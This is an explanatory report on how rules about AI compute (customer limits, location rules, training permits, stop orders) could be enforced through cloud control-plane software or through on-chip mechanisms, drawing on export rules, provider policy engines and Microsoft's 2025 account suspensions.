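# Enforcing rules on AI data centres through software or through controls built into chips

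## What remote enforcement is and why the choice between software and hardware matters

Remote enforcement means making a computer follow a rule, or stop working, on the authority of someone off site. In artificial intelligence (AI), it applies to data centres, where companies train and run large models on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. Governments and chip makers want some control over who uses these chips, which country the chips are in, how much computing goes into a single model and when the work must stop. Export licences, contracts and inspections already provide part of this control. Remote enforcement would add a technical check that doesn't require a visit.

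The idea belongs to a field called compute governance, where "compute" is short for the computing power that trains or runs AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind it. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, and very few companies can produce advanced ones. One of the enforcement proposals in Section 4.C is a licence held on the chip itself, where a small co-processor would store a signed digital certificate. A regulator would periodically renew the authorisation, and the chip's producer would administer it. Changes to the permitted uses would arrive as updates to the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. If the licence were expired or illegitimate, the chip would slow down or not work at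 all.

In footnote 118, attached to the sentence about renewal, the authors concede that remote enforcement need not be "baked in" to hardware. They write that software could conceivably enforce rules across a data centre, and that many cloud providers (companies that rent out computing over the internet) already operate something similar, though they don't name any. If software is enough, a government can enforce rules on the machines now in service. Otherwise, it has to wait for new chips, and the old ones stay outside the scheme for as long as they run.

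The same section of the paper also gives reasons for favouring hardware. Much of what makes an advanced chip difficult to manufacture also makes it difficult to modify, so the hope is that a check inside it would be expensive to defeat, even for an untrustworthy owner. The check also keeps working whoever buys the chip and wherever they take it, which helps if an exporter has sold to the wrong customer. Software is more flexible, but people, including malicious ones, can easily modify it. The paper describes hardware as "likely" more robust, and calls the whole family of mechanisms "highly speculative", with feasibility and robustness still unproven.

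Flexibility probably deserves more weight than it gets in that comparison. Hardware "cannot be patched/updated once fabricated", according to *Flexible Hardware-based Security-aware Mechanisms and Architectures*, so a flaw in the fixed part of a check stays in every chip already sold. The on-chip licence partly avoids this problem by taking its policy from firmware updates, which makes it partly a software proposal.

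Lennart Heim, one of the paper's corresponding authors, argued in 2024 that software or firmware might serve many of the purposes for which people were proposing hardware. The paper includes an example called "digital norm enforcement", in which a regulator caps the compute a customer may use and the cloud provider applies the cap. A developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before getting access, and the provider could restrict that access at any time if it saw signs of a violation. None of this requires a new chip. Sastry and colleagues worry that the profit motive gives providers a reason to grant too much access. They would prefer that regulation determine who gets access and that providers only carry out those decisions.

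### Operators, tenants and the layers between them

The footnote's question became practical in November 2026, when the US government extended its export controls from selling chips to renting them out. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that "remote access" generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

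Renting computing involves two parties, an operator and a tenant. The operator runs the data centre and has physical custody of the servers, so its staff can open a case, replace a part or reinstall anything the hardware will accept. The tenant uses the servers over a network and never touches them. A company that trains models in its own building is an operator without a tenant, and no outside provider controls its access to the machines.

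Between the silicon and the customer's screen lie several layers, listed here from the bottom up.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Carries out the calculations, in circuits that nobody can redraw after manufacture | The chip's designer |
| Firmware | Starts the hardware and manages its basic operation | The maker writes it; the operator installs updates |
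| Driver | Turns a program's requests into commands for the chip | The maker writes it; whoever runs the operating system installs it |
| Hypervisor | Divides a physical server into virtual machines and keeps tenants apart | The operator |
| Operating system | Runs programs and manages files and memory | The tenant, on a rented machine |
| Control plane | Receives every request to create, change or delete computing resources | The operator |

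Suppose a tenant asks for a hundred AI chips. The request goes to the control plane, which runs on the provider's own servers. Software there checks that the account is allowed to have them, picks the machines and instructs the hypervisor on each to start a virtual machine. An operating system then boots, the driver connects to the chips, and the tenant's program begins. Many providers instead pass the chip straight through to the virtual machine, so the driver runs inside the tenant's own operating system. Others rent out whole servers with no hypervisor. In both cases, the tenant controls any check placed in the driver.

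A lower layer can generally stop or override the ones above it, which is the engineering reason for wanting enforcement near the bottom. But the upper layers have more information about the customer. The control plane has a record of the customer's account and of how many chips it holds, while the circuits on a chip process numbers that don't identify the customer. A rule about customers is therefore easiest to apply high in the stack, and a check built into the chip would need someone to supply the customer's identity from outside. Even the operator sees little of the work itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, lists what an operator can ordinarily observe as the number and type of chips a customer uses, when they are in use, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. From this the operator can make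 a fair guess about the work, because a cluster that answers users' queries needs constant internet traffic, whereas one that trains a model typically reads its data from local storage.

### Where a check runs, who administers it and what keeps it in place

People who ask whether enforcement should use hardware or software are often asking three questions whose answers can vary independently: where the check runs, who administers it, and what stops the regulated party from removing it.

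The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for security and governance functions built into data-centre AI hardware (CNAS, 2024). It notes that similar mechanisms are already widely used. One blocks unauthorised applications on iPhones, and Google uses another to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Apple's mechanism restricts a phone that somebody else owns, whereas Google is checking its own equipment and so wants the check to work.

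Hardware can also protect a check written in software. The blogger Vivian Voss describes the firmware of Intel's Management Engine, a small controller built into the company's processors. Intel signs the firmware with a secret key, and the silicon will not run an altered version, so even an owner with full physical possession of the computer cannot substitute other code. A rule written into such firmware would be software by any ordinary definition, but the owner would have to defeat the hardware to remove it.

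The provider administers cloud policy software in the control plane, and tenants cannot remove it because they have no access to the provider's servers. The point that software is easy to modify therefore mostly doesn't apply to tenants, but it still applies fully to the operator, who can change the software at will.

Nvidia's tool for tracking its chips, Fleet Intelligence, is harder to classify. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia made enrolment a condition for cloud firms in South-East Asia that wanted to become official partners. The tool records where each chip is, but by default operators do not have to share that location with Nvidia or the US government. An Nvidia spokesman had said earlier that regulators wanting data would contact the users directly. Firms had a commercial reason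 to keep the tool in place, because partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferential access to its chips.

Later that month Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Reports disagree about who does the verifying. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia checks the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that customers do this themselves, using the tool, when BIS audits them. Infobae's version is probably more accurate, because it attributes the point to Nvidia and fits the earlier account of the tool. The difference matters because an operator that runs its own check is vouching for itself.

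### Four rules to test

Whether software is enough to enforce a rule depends on the rule. This report uses four rules as test cases: a customer limit, a location rule, a training permit and a stop order.

**The customer limit** caps the computing that providers may sell to a class of customer. One example is BIS's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its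 headquarters in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their operator later starts selling capacity to such a company.

TPP is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. The threshold therefore equals about 757 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of about 750.

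**The location rule** requires chips to stay in an authorised country, as in Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, but Infobae notes that nobody yet knows when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. The underlying worry is resale, because a chip sold lawfully to one customer can reach another country through resellers and shell companies, and by then the original operator's software may no longer be on the machine. This rule therefore depends more than the other three on a check that stays with the chip.

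**The training permit** requires permission for any training run above a set size. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a threshold for reporting, and a permit could use the same figure. Sastry and colleagues sketch a version in which chips would start a large job only after several parties had each signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. They regard the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a cruder control, in which encrypted links between components could cap the number of chips working together.

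The customer limit is based on TPP, a rate that a provider can work out by counting chips when it signs the contract. A permit of this kind depends instead on the total number of operations in a training run, which builds up over weeks or months. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would need about fourteen years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Enforcing the permit requires a meter and a way to tell whether operations on different days, perhaps in different buildings, belong to the same model.

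**The stop order** is an instruction to halt work already under way. A regulator might learn that a developer's audit results were false and order its training run to end. On rented machines, the provider can do this by suspending the account with software it already has. With the on-chip licence, the regulator could decline to renew, and the chips would stop or slow down when the certificate ran out, without cooperation from whoever had them by then. The delay would depend on the length of the licence. A one-year licence would be little use against a training run that will finish in a month, while a one-day licence would put a data centre out of action whenever a renewal failed to arrive.

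## How cloud providers enforce rules in software

The policy engine is the cloud software closest to what the 2024 footnote describes. It is a program in the control plane that compares each request with written rules and then allows or refuses it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, all offer one. Companies use them, for example, to keep records inside Europe or to stop employees from renting expensive machines. So the footnote is right that software already enforces rules across data centres, on the authority of people who may never have visited them. This is less similar to government enforcement, though, because the customer usually writes the rules and applies them to its own staff.

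### One request for 1,000 chips

Suppose an engineer at a company that rents from a large provider requests 1,000 Nvidia H100s. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the company needs 125 servers. Together the chips have a TPP of 15.84 million, which is above the US rule's threshold of 12 million. Whether the engineer clicks a button or runs a script, the request goes to the control plane, which runs a series of checks on it. The exact order of the checks varies between providers.

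The control plane first authenticates the message. It identifies the sending account by checking a signature or temporary token that only the account's holder should be able to provide, and it rejects the message if the signature or token is forged or expired. The account may tell the provider little about the company behind it. Finding out who owns that company is a separate step, usually done when the customer signs up.

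The control plane next checks whether the engineer has permission to start this kind of machine. Administrators at the engineer's company set these permissions for each employee's login. The control plane rejects requests by default. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a user can't do anything until someone grants them permissions.

An organisation-wide policy can still block an engineer who has permission. A large company may have hundreds of accounts, each with its own administrator, and its central administrators can set limits that the local ones cannot lift. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, includes a ready-made rule that limits employees to a list of virtual machine types, according to Microsoft's overview of the service. If the company leaves machines with AI chips off the list, the request for 1,000 H100s fails.

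The regional restriction is normally another rule in the same policy engine. With Google Cloud's *Restrict resource locations*, an administrator lists allowed or denied locations, and the control plane blocks the creation of anything outside the permitted area. This differs from the location rule because it relies on the region labels that the provider gives to its own buildings, and the policy engine doesn't check that those labels are correct. It can stop a tenant from choosing chips in the wrong country, but it can't detect that an operator has moved a server across a border.

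The control plane then checks the quota, a ceiling on how much of a resource an account may hold. Providers use quotas to ration scarce hardware and to limit the bill if somebody steals a password. Tenants must ask the provider to raise their quota, so quotas are the nearest existing equivalent of the customer limit. If the quota were 757 H100s, the provider would refuse the request for 1,000, as well as a request for 300 from a customer that already had 500. The quota limits a company only if the provider adds up all the accounts that the company controls.

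If there is room under the quota, a scheduler looks for 125 free servers, preferably close together on the same fast network. Google's internal scheduler, Borg, considers a job's priority, its quota and any constraints in its configuration, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. A refusal at this stage usually means the machines aren't available. A provider could also write a legal limit into the scheduler, such as a maximum number of linked servers for any customer without a permit. That would be a software version of the proposal to cap how many chips can work together.

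The control plane also logs each request, who made it, and whether it was approved. The log doesn't block requests, but an auditor can use it later to find approved requests that should have been denied.

Once the servers start, the control plane is barely involved in the calculations they run. The tenant's program doesn't need approval for each operation or each day of training, so a company that passes every check with 500 chips can keep them running for a year. Azure's policy engine does recheck existing machines once a day, but by default it only flags violations and leaves the machines running.

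### Three policy engines compared

The three large providers' policy engines control somewhat different things. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes a limit on what accounts may do, whereas Azure Policy checks the resource someone is trying to create. Google Cloud's permission system controls who may act, and its Organization Policy Service restricts how they may set up a resource.

| | AWS service control policies | Azure Policy | Google Cloud Organization Policy |
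|---|---|---|---|
| What the engine examines | The action and the account attempting it | The properties of the resource | The configuration of the resource |
| Effect of a new ban on machines already running | They keep running | They keep running, but a daily check flags them | They usually keep running |
| Gaps inside the customer's company | The management account | Any part that an administrator has excluded | Any part where an administrator has overridden the policy |

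An AWS customer with many accounts arranges them in a tree, with the management account at the top. A service control policy limits what the accounts below it may do but never grants permissions. For the engineer's request to succeed, every level of the tree above the account must allow the action, and the account's own administrator must have granted it too. The limit applies even to the root user, the login with full powers over an account. But anyone who controls the management account can switch off this type of policy for the whole organisation. AWS then detaches all these policies at once, and switching the feature back on doesn't restore them.

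These policies also cover only the organisation's own users. If a member account opens its storage to an outsider, the policies don't restrict that outsider. AWS has a second tool for this, the resource control policy, which applies to the resource instead of the person using it. It too exempts the management account.

In Azure Policy, an administrator can write a rule in a structured text format that denies any virtual machine whose type is not on a given list. The engine applies the rule "without concern for who made the change". Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics* explains that this happens before the request reaches the software that would create the machine. Rules that alter a request run first, then rules that deny it, then rules that only record it, so the engine judges the request in its final form. A more permissive rule for one part of a company can't cancel a denial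 set at a higher level, so an administrator who wants an exception has to exclude that part explicitly.

In Google's version, lower levels inherit a policy by default, but an administrator can replace it there. Google also offers a dry-run mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Microsoft likewise recommends starting with rules that only log violations, and AWS warns customers to test a policy on a few accounts first to avoid locking people out of services they need. A regulator could run a new rule in the same logging mode for a month to see which legitimate customers it would have blocked.

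By default, all three leave existing machines alone. Google says that if a new policy forbids something a service is already doing, the service keeps running and the customer has to fix the violation manually. This is meant to keep a new policy from accidentally shutting down a business. For the stop order, it means that a ban on H100s issued this afternoon would leave the engineer's 1,000 chips training until somebody turned them off. Azure comes closest to acting on existing resources, since it rechecks them every 24 hours and lets administrators start repairs in bulk.

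More seriously for a regulator, the customer controls all these rules. The AWS management account, the Azure roles that can edit a policy and the Google administrators who can override one all belong to the customer. To enforce a government's rule, the provider would have to place it above the customer's highest administrator, so that the customer could neither edit it nor grant an exception. This is probably a small technical step, since the control plane already checks every request and providers already set quotas at that level. However, the provider would then be imposing rules on customers through a tool they now use to manage themselves.

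### Admission control in Kubernetes

Many companies that run large clusters use Kubernetes, an open-source system originally from Google that starts programs and spreads them across machines. It handles programs in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. The smallest unit Kubernetes starts is a pod, which is made up of one or more containers.

In Kubernetes, a request to start a pod goes to a central server, which checks the sender's identity and permissions. The request then passes through admission controllers, small pieces of software that can change or refuse it. As in Azure, changes come before refusals. Kubernetes stores the request and lets the scheduler find a machine only after these steps.

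An administrator can add controllers of their own. A rule for the customer limit, with H100s as the only chips in the cluster, might look like this:

```
when a customer asks to start a pod:
    requested = number of AI chips the pod would use
    held      = number of AI chips the customer already uses
    if (requested + held) × 15,840 > 12,000,000:
        refuse, and log the customer, the time and the number requested
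    otherwise:
        allow, and add requested to the customer's total
```

One H100 has a TPP of 15,840. If a customer with 500 H100s asked for 300 more, their total TPP would be 12,672,000, and the controller would reject the request.

Even a rule this short takes some care to implement. A job on 1,000 chips would normally arrive as 125 pods with eight chips each. The controller would admit 94 pods and refuse the other 31, leaving the customer with 752 chips and possibly a program that can't start. If two requests arrive at the same moment, the controller might check both against the old total and admit both, unless it checks and updates the count in a single step. The count also covers only one Kubernetes cluster, so a customer with two clusters would have two allowances unless the provider kept a shared total.

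Where a provider enforces a rule matters more than how well the rule is written. If the provider runs Kubernetes and rents out pods, tenants can't change the controller that enforces the rule. But large tenants often rent bare virtual machines and install Kubernetes themselves. Because they administer the cluster, they can delete the rule, so the provider has to enforce its limit in its own control plane.

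Admission controllers can also check which program a pod contains. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization* lets containers run in the company's managed Kubernetes service only if they carry the required signatures. According to *Strengthening GKE Security with Binary Authorization*, a guide by the software vendor Binadox, a trusted party signs a digital fingerprint of the container, and the controller checks for that signature before it allows the pod. If anyone alters the program, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches.

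Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains why permissions aren't enough. A developer who is allowed to start programs may start the wrong one by accident, or one to which somebody has secretly added cryptocurrency-mining software. Permission checks don't catch either case, because the developer is allowed to start both programs.

### Rules for a provider's own staff

The controls described so far restrict tenants, but Google also restricts its own employees through an internal system called Binary Authorization for Borg, which it first described publicly in December 2019 (Google, 2019). The system is meant to stop an employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, from running a program that reads customers' data. It is a more relevant precedent for rules on operators than the tenant controls are, because it restricts people who have legitimate access to the machines.

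At least one engineer other than the author reviews most new code. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a runnable program and signs a certificate that records which source files went into it. When an employee asks Borg to run the program, they must name the service it will run as, such as a mail service with access to users' messages. Borg's central controller checks the program against that service's policy. If the program doesn't comply, Borg won't start it, even if the employee is otherwise authorised to run it. Changing the policy also requires a review, so an employee can't loosen it first.

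By default, the policy covers settings as well as code. An employee who wants to run an approved program with different settings has to submit them for review. This could be useful for a training permit, because the same training program can produce a small model or a very large one depending on its settings. A regulator could, in principle, sign a program together with a maximum number of training steps, and the scheduler would not run any other combination.

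Cost and scale don't seem to be obstacles. Google Cloud reports that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, and every service on Borg must have a policy.

The exceptions are less encouraging. Services with no access to sensitive data can have a looser policy, or in some cases none. Google rechecks running jobs at least once a day, but when it finds one that breaks the current policy, it notifies the service's owners and leaves the job running. In an emergency, an employee can bypass the check by setting a flag and giving a reason, and doing so alerts the central security team. Google also makes an exception for the "iterative development of machine learning code", which is the kind of work a training permit would have to deal with. Engineers change these programs too often for a person to review each version, so Google uses other controls.

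Binary Authorization for Borg weakens the objection that an operator's staff can change software whenever they like, because it should prevent any one Google employee from doing so alone. Google as a whole can still change the software, because it writes the policies, runs the build system and decides who may use the emergency flag. The system could bind Google itself only if someone outside the company held one of the approval keys and the machines could not run without it.

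### Throttling, suspension and termination

Policy engines mostly act on new requests, so a provider needs other tools when a customer breaks a rule with machines it already has. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes enforcement as one of four roles that providers could play in AI regulation, along with securing systems, keeping records and verifying what customers do. Its examples of enforcement include refusing to run an unlicensed model and disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

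The mildest response is throttling, in which the provider slows the customer's requests or lowers its quota. This has little effect on a training run that already has its chips. A stronger response is suspension, in which the provider blocks the account and stops its services but generally keeps the data, so it can reverse the decision. Termination ends the contract, and the provider eventually deletes the customer's stored data.

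The effect of a suspension on a training run depends heavily on where the developer keeps its checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved in case of a crash. A developer with a recent checkpoint elsewhere can continue on another provider's chips and may lose only a few hours of work. If the only copies are in the suspended account, the work stops until the provider returns them.

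Microsoft cut off two customers in 2025, and their files mattered in both cases. The cases show how a provider applies a rule to an account, although neither involved a training run.

#### The Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit kept as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings in a Dutch data centre, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried the *Guardian*'s text.

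Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence to support parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

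None of Microsoft's software had flagged the problem. An earlier review, which the company reported in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (The Decoder, *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, 2026). The August review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, because the company does not open customers' files in investigations of this kind. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. Microsoft could see that the ministry was using a lot of storage, but it could not tell what the storage was for without the journalists' reporting.

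Microsoft's suspension denied the unit some services, but it probably came too late to deprive the unit of the recordings. The *Guardian*'s sources said that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement, and planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

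Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been within the terms. The summary also promises stricter checks before Microsoft signs national-security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These measures change how people at Microsoft make decisions but add no technical controls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that questions about what the unit stored and how it used the data remain unanswered.

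#### Nayara Energy

The second customer, Nayara Energy, is an Indian oil refiner. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within ten days. Nayara lost access to Outlook email and the Teams messaging program, and switched to an Indian email provider, as Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports. Nayara complained that Microsoft was also denying it access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

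Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft had restored the services by the hearing on 30 July. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the judge then let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if the problem recurred. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to cut the company off. Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was still talking to the European Union about keeping the service going.

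Microsoft had nothing to investigate in the Nayara case because a public list named the customer, and somebody only had to match the name to an account. In the Israeli case, Microsoft had to establish what a customer was doing, which took seven weeks even with newspaper reports to work from. A rule that limits customers by where they are headquartered resembles the Nayara case, at least when the company signs up under its own name. A rule about what a model is for would be much closer to the Israeli case.

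Nayara's suspension was also more forceful, because the refiner hadn't moved its files and so lost access to them as well as its email. But it lasted only days, because the customer could go to court in its own country and the provider could quickly reverse its decision. Quick reversal is clearly an advantage when a suspension is mistaken, but it might be a problem for a regulator trying to halt a dangerous training run, since a lawsuit in another jurisdiction could get the run restarted within a week.

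### Accounts and resources, not purposes

The rules in a policy engine refer to properties that the control plane already holds, such as the account, type of machine, region and number of chips. These properties do not include whether a customer is conducting mass surveillance or training a dangerous model. Azure's software handles a terabyte of phone calls in the same way as a terabyte of holiday photographs, and a request for a thousand H100s could look identical whether the customer plans to train a language model or simulate the climate.

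Providers can narrow this gap a little by using usage data to make a fair guess at the kind of work a customer is running. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues, answering more detailed questions, such as what data a model was trained on, currently requires direct access to the customer's code and data. Microsoft refused to use that access even when it suspected a serious breach of its terms. A provider that routinely inspected customers' work could enforce more rules, but many companies would hesitate to train a valuable model on its machines.

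These tools also cover only the provider's own systems. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates providers' usage and billing records as ready to use for monitoring, but notes that they don't combine information from different providers or cover machines on a company's own premises. The first gap matters when a customer switches providers, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do by moving to AWS. Microsoft's Azure Arc service does let customers extend Azure Policy to other clouds and to their own data centres, but the customer has to connect those machines and can disconnect them. A developer that trains models in its own data centre writes the policies, runs the control plane and decides what counts as an emergency.

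## Applying a compute limit to cloud customers

To enforce the customer limit, a provider must know which company is behind each account and how much computing that company has across all its accounts. To enforce the training permit, it must also know what the customer is running, because chips answering users' questions for a year can perform as many operations as chips training a model. The control plane provides good figures for the amount of computing, but less information about the company and very little about what it is running.

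In 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that the law should require providers to fill these gaps. Regulators often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing reasons to obscure that information. The paper compares providers with airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding, and with banks, which have similar duties to prevent money laundering.

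Each of the paper's four roles for providers would support a compute limit. As a securer, a provider protects a customer's model and data from theft, since a thief with a finished model doesn't need a permit to train one. As a record keeper, it keeps basic records of who used how much computing, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to a customer. As a verifier, it checks facts, such as whether a developer reported a training run that passed a reporting threshold. As an enforcer, it refuses or restricts access. The paper treats reporting to the authorities separately, so a provider could keep records for years and hand them over only when a law required it.

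According to the paper, these roles are likely to be feasible with techniques that providers already have. Providers collect data to bill customers, market services and run their machines efficiently, and they should be able to use it to estimate what kind of work a customer is running and how much computing it has consumed. A real scheme would still need a trial. The burden would fall on few customers, since the paper covers only very large workloads, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

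### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies who a customer is and who owns it. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 800 H100s. The provider asks for its registration papers and learns that a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns it, so the provider asks for that company's papers too. It continues until it reaches the ultimate parent, which is headquartered in Shenzhen. The US rule therefore applies to this customer, although its account shows an address in Singapore and a Singaporean bank card.

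Software can compare the names in those papers with official lists, and repeat the comparison every night in case a list changes. It can't find an owner who isn't in any register, and a person usually has to decide whether the papers are genuine or an explanation is believable.

The US government had tried to give cloud providers this work before. Executive Order 14110, the revoked 2023 order that was the source of the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, told them to run an identification programme for foreign customers and to report when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues noted that the programme left out American customers, and proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers whose computing use reached frontier levels.

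BIS later put pressure on the companies that supply chips to cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in a policy statement about providers that train AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying chips to such a provider raises a "red flag" that somebody may use them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the requirements include know-your-customer procedures that the recipient of the chips uses to prevent unauthorised remote access.

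### Counting chips and operations

To apply the customer limit, the provider adds up the TPP of every chip the customer can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so a Chinese company could rent up to 757 of them without triggering the US rule. This score is based on the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so the score is the same whichever format the customer uses. The limit is also 757 for the H200, which has more memory but the same arithmetic speed. For a chip twice as fast, the limit would be 378 chips.

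Software can easily do this sum if the provider keeps a list of its chips' TPP values, but somebody first has to decide what counts as access. A customer that reserves 800 H100s and leaves half of them idle presumably has access to all 800. Shared clusters are harder, because if ten customers take equal turns on a cluster of 1,000 H100s, all ten would be over the limit if the provider counted peak use, but none would be if it counted average use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that companies will have to devise their own way of measuring TPP reliably across all their customers.

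For the training permit, the provider can use a customer's bills to calculate an upper bound on the customer's operations. A single H100 would need about 14 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, running at full speed on 8-bit numbers. A customer that has bought fewer H100-hours than that can't have reached the threshold on those chips, however efficient its software. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 14 million hours cost $28 million. Most cloud customers never spend close to this much, so the provider could clear them without inspecting their work.

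A customer's total compute depends on how heavily its chips were used. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running on 16-bit numbers would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days at full speed, but would take 195 days at 30 per cent utilisation. The chips have counters that show how busy they are, but on many rented machines the tenant controls the driver that reads those counters. The provider can measure electricity instead, because it runs the power supply and a busy chip draws much more than an idle one. This estimate would have a wide margin of error, so a customer near the threshold would have good reason to dispute it. Some proposals would put the meter on the chip itself.

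### Telling training from other work

A customer that has used 50 million chip-hours might have trained one enormous model or run a popular chatbot. Heim and colleagues think providers could use non-confidential information to tell these apart. When thousands of chips train a model together, they typically calculate for a moment, exchange results and start again, so their network traffic and power use follow a regular rhythm that can last for weeks. A chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it. A workload classifier is a program that uses measurements like these to label each job as training or something else.

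One classifier reportedly reached 95 per cent accuracy on job records from the MIT Supercloud, a university research cluster. That would be a good result for sorting ordinary jobs, but it's weak evidence that the classifier would work for enforcement. The cluster's users presumably had no reason to disguise their jobs, which would also have been far smaller than the training runs that permits are meant to cover.

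A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy may not be enough, even if customers don't disguise their training runs. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs above the permitted size, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those runs and correctly passes 95 per cent of the other jobs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Within the limit | 49 | 931 | 980 |
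| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 68 jobs, and only 19 of them, or 28 per cent, are over the limit. If the provider suspended every flagged job automatically, it would stop 49 innocent customers' work to catch 19 offenders. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. A program that never flagged anything would classify 980 of the 1,000 jobs correctly, making it 98 per cent accurate, but it would catch no violations.

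Checking the bills first would greatly reduce false alarms. If they showed that 900 of the innocent jobs were too small to have reached the limit, the classifier would judge only the other 100 jobs, and it would flag the same 19 offenders but just four innocent jobs. A small team could investigate those 23 cases. The classifier might do worse on these 100 jobs, though, because the remaining innocent jobs are the largest and may look more like big training runs.

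The assumption of 95 per cent also fails if developers try to hide what they are doing. A developer could send meaningless traffic between chips to break up the rhythm, or run a chatbot on the same machines. Both would waste expensive computing, but a developer who expected a refusal might do it anyway. If disguise cut the detection rate to 50 per cent, the provider in the example would catch ten of the 20 runs and still flag 49 innocent jobs. Heim and colleagues list robustness to evasion among the unsolved technical problems.

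Some training is hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers can take much of the computing, and it uses the same calculations as serving users. Confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that the provider can't read it, would also stop the provider from directly inspecting a job it is unsure about. However, Heim and colleagues hope that customers could use it to prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

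### The US remote-access rule

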